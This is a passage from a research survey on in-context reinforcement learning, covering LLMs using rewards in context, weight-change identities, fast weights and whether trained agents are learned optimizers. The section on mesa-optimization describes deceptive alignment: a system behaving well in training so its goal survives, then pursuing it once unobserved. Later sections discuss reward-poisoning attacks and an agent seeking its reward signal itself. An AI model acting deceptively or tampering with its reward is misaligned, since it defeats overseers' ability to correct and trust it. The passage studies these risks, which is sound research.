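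In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each of 100 problems and scored its own steps from 0 to 3. With alternating instructions, it solved 90% of the problems at least once. Independent sampling reached 49%, even though Song and colleagues used the true solution check to select its answers. Reflexion, in which the model writes comments on its failures, reached 44%. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini's best return averaged 88 out of 100 with rewards in the prompt and 74 with Reflexion.

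Performance dropped when Song and colleagues set every reward to zero, and also when they left out the rewards and only asked the model for something different. However, on a scale where 0 means "impossible", a reward of zero wrongly labels good steps as hopeless, so it is not neutral.

The paper's best evidence comes from a task in which the model could not have known the answer. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had to write their abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the attempt. After 200 rounds, the model with rewards reached 0.59, while the best of 1,024 independent samples reached 0.44. This measure does not penalise extra words, so longer abstracts might explain part of the gain. The comparisons included other methods, such as Reflexion at 0.46, but not the same prompts without the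 rewards.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran that control on other tasks. Their main model, Qwen-3.5-9B, made repeated attempts at 40 tasks each from ScienceWorld and two programming benchmarks, MBPP+ and HumanEval+. In the programming tasks, the reward is the share of tests that the code passes. The prompt showed earlier attempts with their true rewards, flipped rewards, random rewards or no rewards. In all four cases, the model did clearly better than it did without any history. It did slightly worse with flipped rewards than with true ones on the programming tasks. Making the rewards random or removing them made no significant difference on any of the benchmarks.

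On HumanEval+, scores were 3.7 percentage points higher with true rewards than with missing ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from −5.6 to 13.0, so the data are still compatible with a benefit of 10 points, as well as with no benefit.

Kwon and colleagues also tested six models with a fixed set of five attempts in the prompt. Of 360 combinations of task and model, 147 did better with this history than without it, but only 14 counted as "reward-sensitive", meaning that they did strictly better with true rewards than with either random or flipped ones. If rewards had no effect and ties never occurred, true rewards would come first in about a third of the 147 cases, or 49. The much lower count suggests that many results were ties, which the researchers counted as evidence against sensitivity.

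Their most informative experiment measured copying. For each programming task, they put ten attempts in the prompt, generated 500 new programs, and counted how many had the same structure as the worst or best attempt.

| What the prompt contained | Copies of the worst attempt | Copies of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
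| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True rewards, with this attempt placed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |

The appendix gives 14.9% instead of 13.2% for the best attempt placed last. Showing the model a failed attempt makes it more likely to repeat that attempt, even when the attempt is shown with a truthful low reward. Instructing the model to try something different barely reduced copying.

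Kwon and colleagues conclude that rewards have only about 14% of the effect of showing an attempt. They measured how much an attempt's average log-probability per token rises when the attempt is in the prompt. For the worst attempt, the rise was 0.416 without rewards, and adding a reward label changed it by at most 0.058, or 14%. But this compares each label with no label. The rise was 0.360 with the true label and 0.474 with the flipped one, a gap of 0.114, or 27% of the rise without rewards. For the best attempt, showing it without a reward raised the copying rate by only 0.7 percentage points, and adding the true reward raised it by another 1.2.

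They also found that damaged attempts helped about as much as intact ones. On MBPP+, the average reward was 0.245 with real attempts in the prompt, 0.243 with their lines shuffled and 0.242 with a syntax error inserted. It fell to 0.122 when the attempts came from a different task, so the researchers argue that relevance to the task is essential. Their ScienceWorld results hardly support this. The score there was −43.0 with attempts from another task and −42.2 with the model's own history, a difference well within the variation between samples.

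Both studies found that past attempts help and that models respond to the rewards. Song and colleagues also looked for attention heads that respond to rewards by randomly labelling attempts in Qwen3-32B's context with a reward of 1 or 10. Of the model's 2,048 heads, 597 attended significantly more to attempts with one of the two labels, compared with about 102 expected by chance. However, with 500 observations per head, even a correlation as weak as 0.09 is significant, and the researchers did not test whether switching these heads off changes the model's behavior.

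The two studies conflict over how much of the improvement depends on the rewards, but neither refutes the other because their methods differed. Both used ScienceWorld, though with different models and instructions. Song and colleagues scored their tests without rewards by the best result so far, whereas Kwon and colleagues compared final scores.

Part of the disagreement may arise because rewards add more information in some tasks than in others. A model can often judge a program by reading it, so a label with the test score adds little. In Demircan and colleagues' two-step task, the points are the only clue to the best route. The results on that task disprove the general claim that language models ignore rewards, but they don't establish that the models learn by reinforcement, since copying the best episode would also use the points. Flipping the points in that task would be a simple test,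 because a model that relied on them should settle on the worst route.

Kwon and colleagues did not test any model that they know to have more than 100 billion parameters. They also found that flipping the rewards in ScienceWorld was more harmful when the rewards were words, from "failure" to "success", than when they were numbers. The weak effect may therefore be partly due to the format of the reward.

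### Language agents trained across episodes

Neither study trained its models to use rewards in context, but some newer language agents are trained to do so, which makes them much closer to RL² agents. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) presents LaMer, which trains agents over whole trials, as RL² does. Between episodes, the agent writes a reflection on what happened, and this text stays in its context. A discount factor γ_traj, between 0 and 1, sets how much credit an action gets for rewards in later episodes. At 0, the agent would have no incentive to explore for the benefit of later episodes.

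*MAGE* (2026) applies a similar scheme to games with other players. Its agents train against varied opponents, with past episodes and reflections in the context, and reportedly adapt well to opponents absent from training. This suggests that they learned more than a fixed reply to each familiar opponent. They might still be recognising a new opponent as similar to an old one, as Alver and Precup's view of RL² would predict.

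A third system, *Meta-TTL* (2026), stores what it learns as text instead. Its inner loop rewrites an agent's standing instructions after each episode. Its outer loop searches for better directions for this rewriting and keeps a new version only if it improves results on validation tasks. Later episodes count for more, so a session that improves scores higher than one that declines by the same amount. Researchers can read the directions for rewriting without interpretability tools, but they would still have to find out how the language model carries them out.

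No one seems to have published an analysis of the activations or weights of a language agent trained in this way. Such an analysis would be a natural next step after the work on Llama. Researchers could flip the rewards in the agent's context, both before and after meta-training, to test whether the training made it rely more on rewards. If it did, the features that changed during training would be good candidates for a learned update rule. Finding those features requires a way to compare features across versions of a model.

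### Following the same features through training

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, developed such a method for ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. If researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder on each version of a model, feature 12 in one has nothing to do with feature 12 in the next. Du and colleagues therefore trained one autoencoder on activations from the original model and all its later versions together, then applied it unchanged to each. The drift of a feature f is

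Δ_f = (mean activation after training) − (mean activation before)

on the same prompts. Demircan and colleagues kept the weights fixed and let the context change, whereas here the prompts stay fixed and the weights change.

The main experiment used 13 versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct taken from a 600-step training run on mathematics. The model received a reward only if its answer was correct and inside a required tag or box. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest drift at layer 27, near the output, was more than four times the largest at layer 6. The features that grew stronger responded mostly to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. Those that weakened included features for the people, objects and units in a problem.

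To test whether the stronger features caused the improvement, Du and colleagues added their directions to the original model's activations at layer 27, without changing any weights:

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | In the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

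Most of the apparent gain came from presenting answers in the rewarded format. Adding a fixed set of directions reproduced it, but adding random directions did not. The mathematics also improved somewhat with 2,000 further training steps, which raised the share of answers that were correct in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

Arithmetic did not transfer so easily. Du and colleagues found another small set of features, these related to arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. Forcing the arithmetic features to be active in the original model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points that reinforcement learning had added in that test. The trained model kept these features active while it wrote its solution, whereas in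 the original model they faded. Adding a fixed amount to the activations therefore could not replace what the new weights did over many tokens.

The autoencoder does not explain about 52% of the variance in the activations at layer 27. A new feature could lie in that unexplained variance, so a small drift in the known features does not prove that little changed. The interventions had clear effects only in the smallest model and were inconclusive in the versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

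One experiment compared learning in the weights with learning from the prompt. On GSM8K, a few worked examples in the prompt raised the original model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the model trained with reinforcement learning reached without examples. The examples also changed the features in partly the same way as training had, with a correlation of 0.46. On harder problems, examples raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after reinforcement learning. The examples contained solutions to copy but no rewards, so the experiment does not show whether rewards in a prompt would change the same features.

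## When context acts like a temporary change of weights

In Du and colleagues' experiment, worked examples in the prompt changed a language model's features in partly the same way as training did. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove a more exact correspondence in *Learning without training*. For any context given to a transformer, some change to its weights would produce the same output without that context.

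### The rank-one identity

In each block of a transformer, an attention layer passes its output to a feed-forward network, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Suppose the attention output for the current query is a without the context and a + d with it. The context then changes the product from Wa to W(a + d). Keeping the input at a and replacing W with W + ΔW has the same effect if

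ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because aᵀa equals ‖a‖², so that

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wd(aᵀa)/‖a‖² = W(a + d)

The rest of the network receives the same numbers either way, provided a is not zero. ΔW is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one and has no effect on inputs perpendicular to a.

For example, let W = [1 0; 0 2], a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). With the context, the layer computes W(a + d) = W(1, 1) = (1, 2). Since Wd = (0, 2) and a has length one, ΔW = [0 0; 2 0]. The changed matrix W + ΔW = [1 0; 2 2] gives the same output, (1, 2), from the original input (1, 0).

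Other changes would work too, because the second entry of a is zero and the right-hand column of ΔW could therefore contain any numbers. Dherin and colleagues choose the smallest change, measured by the sum of its squared entries. In transformers, skip connections also carry the attention output past W, so the researchers add d to a later bias as well.

### Checking the identity in real networks

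*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the sequence, every block, and the arrangement of normalisation layers that most language models use. Many of these models have no biases to absorb d, but *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that a later weight matrix or the scale of a normalisation layer can absorb it instead.

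All three groups compared the original network, given the context, with a changed network that had no context:

| Study | Network | Task | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dherin and colleagues | 10-layer transformer | Linear regression from examples in the context | Block outputs agreed to about 10⁻⁶ |
| Innocenti and Achour | 5-layer transformer | Linear regression from examples in the context | Nearly identical test losses |
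| Goldwaser and colleagues | Gemma 3 and Falcon | Writing text from a prompt, in one case with an image | Identical tokens at 32-bit precision |

An algebraic identity can fail such a test only because of rounding errors or a mistake in the formula. In Gemma with 16-bit numbers, rounding meant that the simplest version of the change produced the same token 87.5% of the time. A numerically more stable version raised this to 100%.

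Goldwaser and colleagues first had to run the model with its full context to find out which activations the changed weights should reproduce. They repeated this for every new token. The matrix therefore describes what the context did. They calculated it afterwards, and the model never computes it while it runs.

Innocenti and Achour also compared the weight changes implied for different tokens and found a similar pattern of alignment in every block. All the changes within a block share the same row, aᵀ, so the alignment between two of them is the cosine of the angle between their columns. Each column is W times a difference between activations, so the comparison measures activations, although the results appear to be about weights.

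### Why this is not yet evidence of learning

The identity holds for any context, whether or not it contains a useful record of rewards. It also holds for an untrained network with random weights.

The implied weight change also depends on the query. Suppose a second query gives a = (0, 1) in the example above, and the context again adds d = (0, 1). The correct output is now W(0, 2) = (0, 4), and the formula gives ΔW = [0 0; 0 2]. The change calculated for the first query would leave the output at (0, 2). So even when the context shifts every query by the same amount, no single rank-one change from this formula works for all of them. Adding a constant bias of Wd = (0, 2) would work for both queries and would be a simpler description of what the context did.

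Researchers can also choose which layers to change. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many weight changes give the same output, and that in theory changing the last layer alone could reproduce the effect of the whole context. They spread the change across the layers partly to keep it small in each one. A large implied change in a particular layer is therefore weak evidence that the model learned something there.

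Dherin and colleagues also write the sequence of implied weight changes, one for each token added to the context, as gradient descent. They acknowledge that this form is purely algebraic. If a step adds some matrix G to the weights W, then it is gradient descent with step size h on the loss −trace(GᵀW)/h. A new loss of this kind can be written for every step, even one that serves no purpose. For linear attention, they choose weights by hand that make the implied change equal one gradient step on a real objective, the squared error on the examples. This shows that a transformer could learn this way, as the hand-built TD transformers showed for value estimates.

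Their evidence from a trained network is more relevant. They took a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression and fine-tuned one copy with ordinary gradient descent on the same examples that another copy received as context. Test error fell similarly in both copies, and the weight changes implied by the context pointed in much the same direction as those made by fine-tuning. The identity does not guarantee this result, which comes from a particular network and task. Repeating the comparison with an untrained network, or with wrong answers in the examples, would show how much of the alignment reflects learning.

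In another experiment, they replaced attention with a recurrent layer. The implied weight changes from successive examples shrank towards zero with attention but not with the recurrent layer, and the researchers suggest that this explains why recurrent networks learn less well in context. A simpler explanation for the shrinking is that softmax attention computes an average. If it attends about equally to n entries, adding another changes the average by an amount roughly proportional to 1/n, whether or not the new entry is useful. Recurrent RL² agents also generally did as well as transformer ones in Laskin and colleagues' experiments, so the lack of shrinking need not prevent an agent from learning.

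Dherin and colleagues also looked for a single fixed weight change that could replace the context for many queries. They fitted it by least squares on up to 100 queries and tested it on 100 others. As they used more queries for fitting, the error on the test queries approached the error on the fitted ones. This is closer to what "learning" normally means, because the same stored change has to work on unfamiliar inputs. But the task was linear regression, which is a favourable case because the correct answer is a linear function of the query.

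### When the memory really is a matrix

In linear attention, which omits the softmax, one matrix can hold the context's entire contribution for every query. Each past entry has a key k and a value v, and the current query is q. The context adds

d = Σ v(kᵀq) = Sq, where S = Σ vkᵀ

The matrix S does not depend on the query. Each new entry adds its own vkᵀ to S, and S multiplies a query just as a weight matrix multiplies an input. Researchers call such a matrix "fast weights" because it changes with every entry, while the ordinary weights that produce the keys, values and queries stay fixed.

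A hand-built bandit memory shows what S can contain. Let the key be (1, 0) for a left pull and (0, 1) for a right pull, and let the value be (reward, 1). After three left pulls that pay 1, 0 and 1, and one right pull that pays 1,

S = [2 1; 3 1]

The query (1, 0) returns (2, 3), meaning two wins in three left pulls. The matrix holds the counts that a Bayesian learner needs, and anyone who knows how the fixed weights form the keys and values can read those counts without a probe.

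The same layer could instead store every key and value and reread them for each query. Its outputs would be identical, but S would never exist in memory. Whether such an agent has changing weights or only a growing list of activations therefore depends on the implementation.

Layers trained at test time go further. Their memory consists of the weights of a small model, and each new entry triggers a step of gradient descent on those weights. If the small model is a matrix S and its loss is ½‖v − Sk‖², the step is

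S ← S + η(v − Sk)kᵀ

where η is the step size. With the bandit keys above and the reward alone as the value, this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule for the chosen arm, with learning rate η. Here nobody needs to search the network for a learning algorithm, because the designers put one there. What the outer loop contributes is the keys and values, which determine what the small model learns to predict.

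### A network that writes the policy's weights

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (Beck, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) combines one with an RL²-style agent. In the paper's RL² baseline, a recurrent network summarises the history and passes the summary to a policy network with fixed weights. In the hypernetwork version, the hypernetwork uses the summary to generate all the weights and biases of the policy network, which receives the current state as input. The policy network's weights therefore change at every step, while the weights of the recurrent network and the hypernetwork stay frozen during a task.

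The hypernetwork agent earned the highest returns in three grid worlds and on three of four simulated walking and running benchmarks, though the margin was small on one of those benchmarks. Part of the advantage came from giving the policy direct access to the current state. When Beck and colleagues gave an ordinary recurrent agent the same access, it matched the hypernetwork on two of the walking and running benchmarks but did worse on the other tasks. Most results average only three training runs. In his later thesis, *Representations in Zero-Shot Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beck adds that hypernetworks need a suitable initialisation to train stably.

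That initialisation would also help anyone studying the agent. It sets the hypernetwork's last weight matrix to zero, so before training every history produces the same policy. The generated weights therefore have no reservoir effect at the start, and any later dependence on history must have arisen during their training, though some of it may still be irrelevant to the task.

In the standard configuration, 256 recurrent units determine more than 98,000 policy weights, so the weights cannot hold more information about the history than the recurrent network does. A researcher could subtract the policy weights at the start of a trial from those at the end, then use singular value decomposition to split the difference into rank-one parts ordered by size. The largest parts would show which inputs the policy now treats differently. If the policy used bilinear layers, Pearce and colleagues' decomposition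 would also apply at every step. To test whether the changes affect behavior, the researcher could insert the policy weights from one task into an agent facing another and check whether it pursued the first task's goal.

No published study appears to do this with a meta-RL agent, either for a generated policy or for a fast-weight matrix. Beck and colleagues measured how sensitive the network's output was to its summary of the history, but not what the generated weights computed. Even fully understanding those weights would explain only the agent's current policy, because the rule for changing that policy after the next reward is in the fixed weights of the recurrent network and the hypernetwork.

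### Comparing a model before and after

When training changes a model's weights, researchers can compare checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different times. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 language models fine-tuned on a narrow subject or habit. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the average differences into words, and also added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote.

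The results often revealed the subject of the training. One model had trained only on sequences of numbers that made it fond of cats, and its activation difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty". A language-model agent that had these results and could send five prompts to each pair of models identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the results identified it in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

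The method works much less well after broader training. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, and mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data removed most of the signal. Minder and colleagues suspect that the narrowly trained models had overfitted, which biased them towards the subject of their training even where it was irrelevant. A meta-RL agent's outer loop covers many different tasks, so comparing checkpoints from before and after it might reveal little.

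Comparing checkpoints cannot reveal what the agent learns within a task, because its stored weights are the same before and after. Two copies with empty memories would have identical activations on any text or maze. Researchers would instead have to keep the weights fixed and run the same inputs with and without the agent's saved hidden state or context. In a transformer, the resulting difference in attention output is the d of the rank-one identity, and researchers could try Minder and colleagues' methods for interpreting differences on it. Once the trial ends and the memory resets, this comparison is possible only if someone has saved the memory or a full history from which to recompute it.

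## What would count as finding a learned optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition, an agent can learn within a trial without containing a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer.

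Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle only because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, and the cap is not an optimizer because it does no searching itself.

Bayes-optimal play doesn't show whether a bandit agent is a learned optimizer. An agent could play this way by working through the recursion for Q(a) before every pull and comparing the arms by their expected total reward, which would meet the definition. But the result of the recursion depends only on each arm's wins and losses, so someone could run it in advance for every possible set of counts and store the best arm for each. For a two-armed bandit, this table needs 70 entries for 5 pulls and 8,855 for 20. An agent that reads its next pull from the table behaves exactly like the agent that searches, but does not compare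 the arms. Mikulik and colleagues' networks came close to Bayes-optimal play over 20 pulls, which is compatible with either design.

### A goal that nobody chose

The outer loop keeps whatever weights earn reward. If those weights implement a search, its objective is one that happened to work during training, and no programmer specified it. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) calls the training objective the base objective and the learned search's objective the mesa-objective.

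Its example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward in these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent that seeks red things navigates skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. The worry is that an agent can remain capable while pursuing the wrong goal, and that ordinary training data can't reveal this.

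*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses the term "behavioural objective" for the objective that a perfect method of inference would recover from a system's behaviour. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, if "do what this brick does" counts as an objective. A reward function that fits an agent's choices therefore doesn't prove that the agent uses that function.

The paper also describes a more speculative case, deceptive alignment. Suppose an optimizer's objective extends beyond the next weight update, and the optimizer has some model of what training selects for. It could then score well during training so that its objective survives, and pursue that objective once it expects no more updates. A bandit agent with 48 units is far from having the knowledge this requires. But the paper lists differences between training and deployment that such a system might detect. Two of them, a longer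 run and more accumulated memories, arise naturally for agents that learn in a hidden state or a context. A test no longer than a training trial would miss any behavior that appears only after that point.

All this assumes that a system that searches tends to have a coherent objective. The paper concedes that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

### Does fast learning count?

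In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang and colleagues claimed that training a network's weights with ordinary reinforcement learning creates a second reinforcement-learning algorithm that runs entirely in the network's activations. They thought this would happen whenever the network has memory and the training tasks are related.

In 2020, people concerned with AI safety disagreed about what this implied. To some, it looked like a clear case of a learned optimizer. The researchers had not designed the second algorithm, and the conditions are so general that many future systems would meet them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* had already described the two RL² papers of 2016 as seemingly the closest existing machine learning had come to producing mesa-optimizers.

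Critics replied that basic theory predicts the result. If an agent can't observe which arm is best, any good policy has to depend on what the agent has seen so far. Training that succeeds at all will therefore produce an agent whose behaviour changes with experience. In terms of odds,

odds(optimizer | it adapts) = odds(optimizer) × P(it adapts | optimizer) / P(it adapts | no optimizer)

and if a well-trained agent is almost certain to adapt either way, the fraction is close to one and the odds hardly move. This reply doesn't deny that the agent learns in its activations. "It conditions on its observations" and "it runs a learning algorithm" can both be true of the same network.

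Defenders of the optimizer reading argue that these networks do much more than follow a crude rule, such as repeating recently rewarded actions, because they track something like the sufficient statistics of a Bayesian learner. The evidence from bandits supports them on this. But tracking these statistics doesn't show that a network searches, because an agent that looks up its actions in the table of 8,855 entries also needs them. The search took place earlier, when someone filled in the table. In a trained network, the outer loop may have done the search during training.

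A broader definition that counts every fast learner as an optimizer would avoid the difficulty, but it would make the question trivial. A generally capable agent has to learn quickly, so it would automatically count as an optimizer, and nobody would need to examine its internals to find out. The probability that training produces a learned optimizer would then just be the probability that it produces a capable agent.

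*Selection vs Control* objects to the narrow definition instead. It separates selection, which picks from a set of candidates, from control, which steers a single course of events as a thermostat does, and argues that both deserve to be called optimization. A controller need not represent an objective explicitly, so an observer may have to infer one, and no single choice is correct. On a bandit, an RL² agent is at least a controller, because it can't take back a pull. It may also select among candidates internally. The distinction matters for the worry about goals because a controller that does no search could still steer competently towards the wrong result.

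### Gradient steps inside a sequence predictor

A more concrete case comes from networks that only predict. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next element of sequences from simulated physical systems. In the simplest tasks, a hidden matrix turns each element s into the next one. The researchers suspected that the network fits its own linear model, Φ, to each sequence as it reads it, by reducing

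L(Φ) = Σ ½‖s_{i+1} − Φsᵢ‖²

where the sum runs over the pairs of neighbouring elements so far. They call this process a mesa-optimizer because training produced it and nobody built it in.

In the sequence 1, 2, 4, each number doubles the last, so the next should be 8. The pairs are 1→2 and 2→4. If Φ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, one gradient step sets Φ to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, which predicts 4. The next two steps give 1.5 and 1.75, which predict 6 and 7.

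Linear attention can take such a step without computing Φ explicitly. It multiplies the current number, 4, by the first number of each pair to get scores of 4 and 8. It then multiplies these scores by the prediction errors, 2 and 4, adds the results to get 40, and scales by 0.1. This gives 4, the same prediction as one gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues constructed weights that do this for vectors, provided each position in the input already contains both the current element and the previous one.

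Simply stacking such layers doesn't work well, because each position can use only earlier elements, and the repeated steps then become biased. The researchers found another design in which the early layers rescale the current element so that a single step lands close to the best answer. In the example, dividing 4 by 1² + 2² gives 0.8. The scores become 0.8 and 1.6, and one step of size 1 predicts 1.6 + 6.4 = 8. For vectors, the rescaled input is approximately

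(SSᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹s

where the columns of S are the earlier elements and λ sets how strongly the method prefers small values in Φ.

The weights provide the clearest evidence in the smallest network. After training, the weights of a single linear attention layer closely matched the constructed weights, and one gradient step with a suitable starting Φ and step size reproduced the layer's outputs. The researchers supplied the elements already in pairs for this test.

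In six-layer networks, the weights were also highly regular. A formula with 16 parameters could replace the 3,200 weights in each attention head with almost no loss in accuracy. However, von Oswald and colleagues found this formula hard to interpret or to connect exactly with their construction. The formula did not identify the network's algorithm, so they turned to probes.

One set of probes predicted the next element from each layer's activations, and another predicted the rescaled input. Both improved with depth and sequence length. The next-element result is weak evidence, because any network whose layers each contribute to a good prediction would produce the same pattern. The rescaled input is a more specific prediction of the theory. Changing it inside the network and checking whether the output changes by the amount the theory predicts would test whether the network uses it.

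Standard transformers with softmax attention gave similar results, even when the researchers supplied one element at a time. The first layer learned to put neighbouring elements together. When the elements had many dimensions, later attention layers behaved almost linearly, and a linear layer trained to imitate one of them could replace it with little loss. This is evidence against a rival explanation, that the network finds the most similar earlier element and copies what came next, because that method needs softmax to behave strongly nonlinearly. The method's errors also grow with the number of dimensions.

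The theory also explains a mistake the networks made on a task they were not trained on. Von Oswald and colleagues gave them a list of inputs and labels, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, followed by a new input to label. The networks improved with more examples, but less than they could have. They had learned to pair each item with the next, so they also treated x₂ as the label for y₁. An ordinary least-squares program that made the same false pairs had a similar error curve, including a brief rise before the improvement.

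### Does a gradient step make an optimizer?

These networks improve a prediction step by step, which the bandit studies did not establish for their agents. It is less clear whether the networks represent an objective explicitly, because the constructed layer computes the change that would reduce the squared error L(Φ) without computing the value of L(Φ) itself.

The one-unit toy agent's update rule, h ← h + 0.1(u − h), is one gradient step on ½(u − h)². Under a generous definition, that makes a single unit with two weights an optimizer. For one unit, any smooth update rule is a gradient step on some loss, because one can integrate the rule to find a loss that fits.

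A stricter criterion requires the search to work for more than one objective. Ordinary training software computes the gradient of whatever loss a programmer supplies. Von Oswald and colleagues' layers compute one fixed function, the gradient of squared error, and have no separate part that someone could replace to make them minimise absolute error instead. A network that could switch between several losses after a change to the prompt or to one weight would fall between these two cases. Which of these systems count as optimizers is partly a matter of convention.

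Some learning rules, such as TD, have no objective to find. If the TD update were the gradient of a loss, the influence of one state's value on another state's update would have to be the same in both directions. When three states with separate features, S0, S1 and S2, follow one another in a circle, the update for S0 uses the value of S1, but the update for S1 uses the value of S2 and not that of S0, so no loss has this update as its gradient. The University of Virginia's TD transformers therefore improve their estimates by internal steps without descending any fixed objective.

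Finally, a sequence predictor's objective measures how well a model fits its context. The worry about red doors is about objectives for what happens in the world, and a network could be very good at fitting lines without having any objective of that kind.

### Three claims to establish

Three claims each need their own evidence: that a network adapts, that it improves a candidate answer through internal steps, and that it has an objective distinct from the reward signal. Much of the confusion comes from treating them as one claim.

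| Claim | Weights could show | Activations could show | Interventions could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network adapts | How past rewards enter its memory | What the memory contains about the task | Whether a transplanted memory brings the adaptation with it |
| It improves an answer by internal steps | An update that recurs across layers or time steps | Candidates that get better before the agent acts | Whether changing an early candidate changes later ones as the update predicts |
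| It has a distinct objective | How candidates get their scores | A goal or score that can differ from recent rewards | Whether changing the goal redirects the agent and leaves its skills intact |

Adaptation is the easiest to establish. Researchers freeze the weights and watch performance on new tasks. They then withhold the reward, as Wang and colleagues did in 2016, to check that the agent learns from it. Li and colleagues' maze agent meets the standard for interventions because it settled quickly on its route after they restored its hidden state from an earlier success.

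Evidence for internal steps has to rule out improvement that comes from new observations. A useful test for a recurrent agent would be to run the network for a few extra time steps on an uninformative input before it acts. If a decoded plan improves during the pause, the improvement came from the network's own computation. An agent that looks up its answer in a table would not improve. Experimenters would have to choose the input carefully, because seeing the same view twice could indicate to the agent that it has bumped into a wall, which would be new evidence.

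These two claims are easy to confuse in the case of algorithm distillation. Laskin and colleagues' transformer clearly adapts, but a rule as simple as returning to where it last got a reward could explain much of that adaptation.

In the third claim, "distinct" means that the network contains its own criterion for ranking candidates, which it keeps using when the reward input is absent or wrong. An agent whose criterion exactly matches the reward its designers intended can still be a learned optimizer. A decodable value, or even a value output like that of Wang and colleagues' LSTM, isn't enough evidence, because the agent may not use its prediction of reward to choose.

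### Feeding an agent false rewards

When an RL² agent's weights are frozen, it receives reward only as an input, which a researcher can set to any number. The obvious experiment is to supply false rewards and see whether the agent follows them.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) treats in-context learning as a security risk. Unlike an ordinary fixed policy, an in-context learner responds to rewards after training, so an attacker can target the learning algorithm it runs in context by supplying false rewards at test time.

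Recall the agent that trained on only two bandits, one that pays 90% of the time on the left and 10% on the right, and its mirror image. Put it in front of the first bandit and swap its reward inputs, so that every win reads as 0 and every loss as 1. The left arm now seems to fail nine times in ten, and the agent moves to the right arm. It has followed the signal, but at least three kinds of agent would do so:

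- An agent that repeats rewarded actions and switches after failures has no objective and follows the signal mechanically.
- An agent that recognises tasks divides its odds for the first bandit by 9 after every apparent failure on the left. It may be looking for the arm that really pays and have drawn the wrong conclusion from false evidence.
- An agent that searches for actions to make its reward input as high as possible has the signal itself as its goal.

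If the agent ignores the false rewards and stays with the left arm, it could have some other goal, or it could have seen too much evidence to switch quickly. Five true wins on the left put the odds for the first bandit at 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1, and it takes five false failures to bring them back to even. The same agent would therefore appear to resist the signal in a test of four pulls and follow it in a test of ten. A fixed habit or a visible cue that already identifies the task would also produce resistance. Language models that mostly copied their past attempts barely reacted to flipped rewards too, which doesn't suggest a hidden goal.

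A richer environment helps somewhat. In the red-door maze, a researcher could add a lever that sets the reward input to 1 without opening a door, and let the agent discover it. The researcher could then move the lever and block the usual path. If the agent still reached the lever by a new route, a habit of repeating rewarded moves would no longer explain its behaviour.

Even then, meta-training leaves the agent's goal ambiguous. If the training tasks differed in which object gave reward, the agent could learn what each task required only from the reward signal. When a lever gives reward, the agent should conclude that the lever is the goal in that task. An agent whose goal is to do the task and an agent whose goal is to get the reward signal would both go to the lever, and training did not reward either for distinguishing the two goals.

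Researchers could supply such a reason by including trials in which a visible mark means that the reward input is false, while the outer loop continues to use the true reward. An agent that learned to discount the marked signals would be using rewards as evidence. But this wouldn't show what the original agent was pursuing, because the new training would have taught the agent to discount them. The same limit applies to agents trained to withstand poisoned rewards. To learn about the original agent, researchers have to find what it represents as its goal and check whether false rewards change that representation or bypass it.

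### Subgoals that researchers can decode and steer

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (December 2025) shows what finding such a representation might involve. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues trained networks to predict the behaviour of other agents, which visited coloured locations in a particular order. One environment was a grid with randomly placed walls, and the other was a simulation of a four-legged robot. The training data contained observations and actions, but no rewards and no labels for the colour an agent was heading towards.

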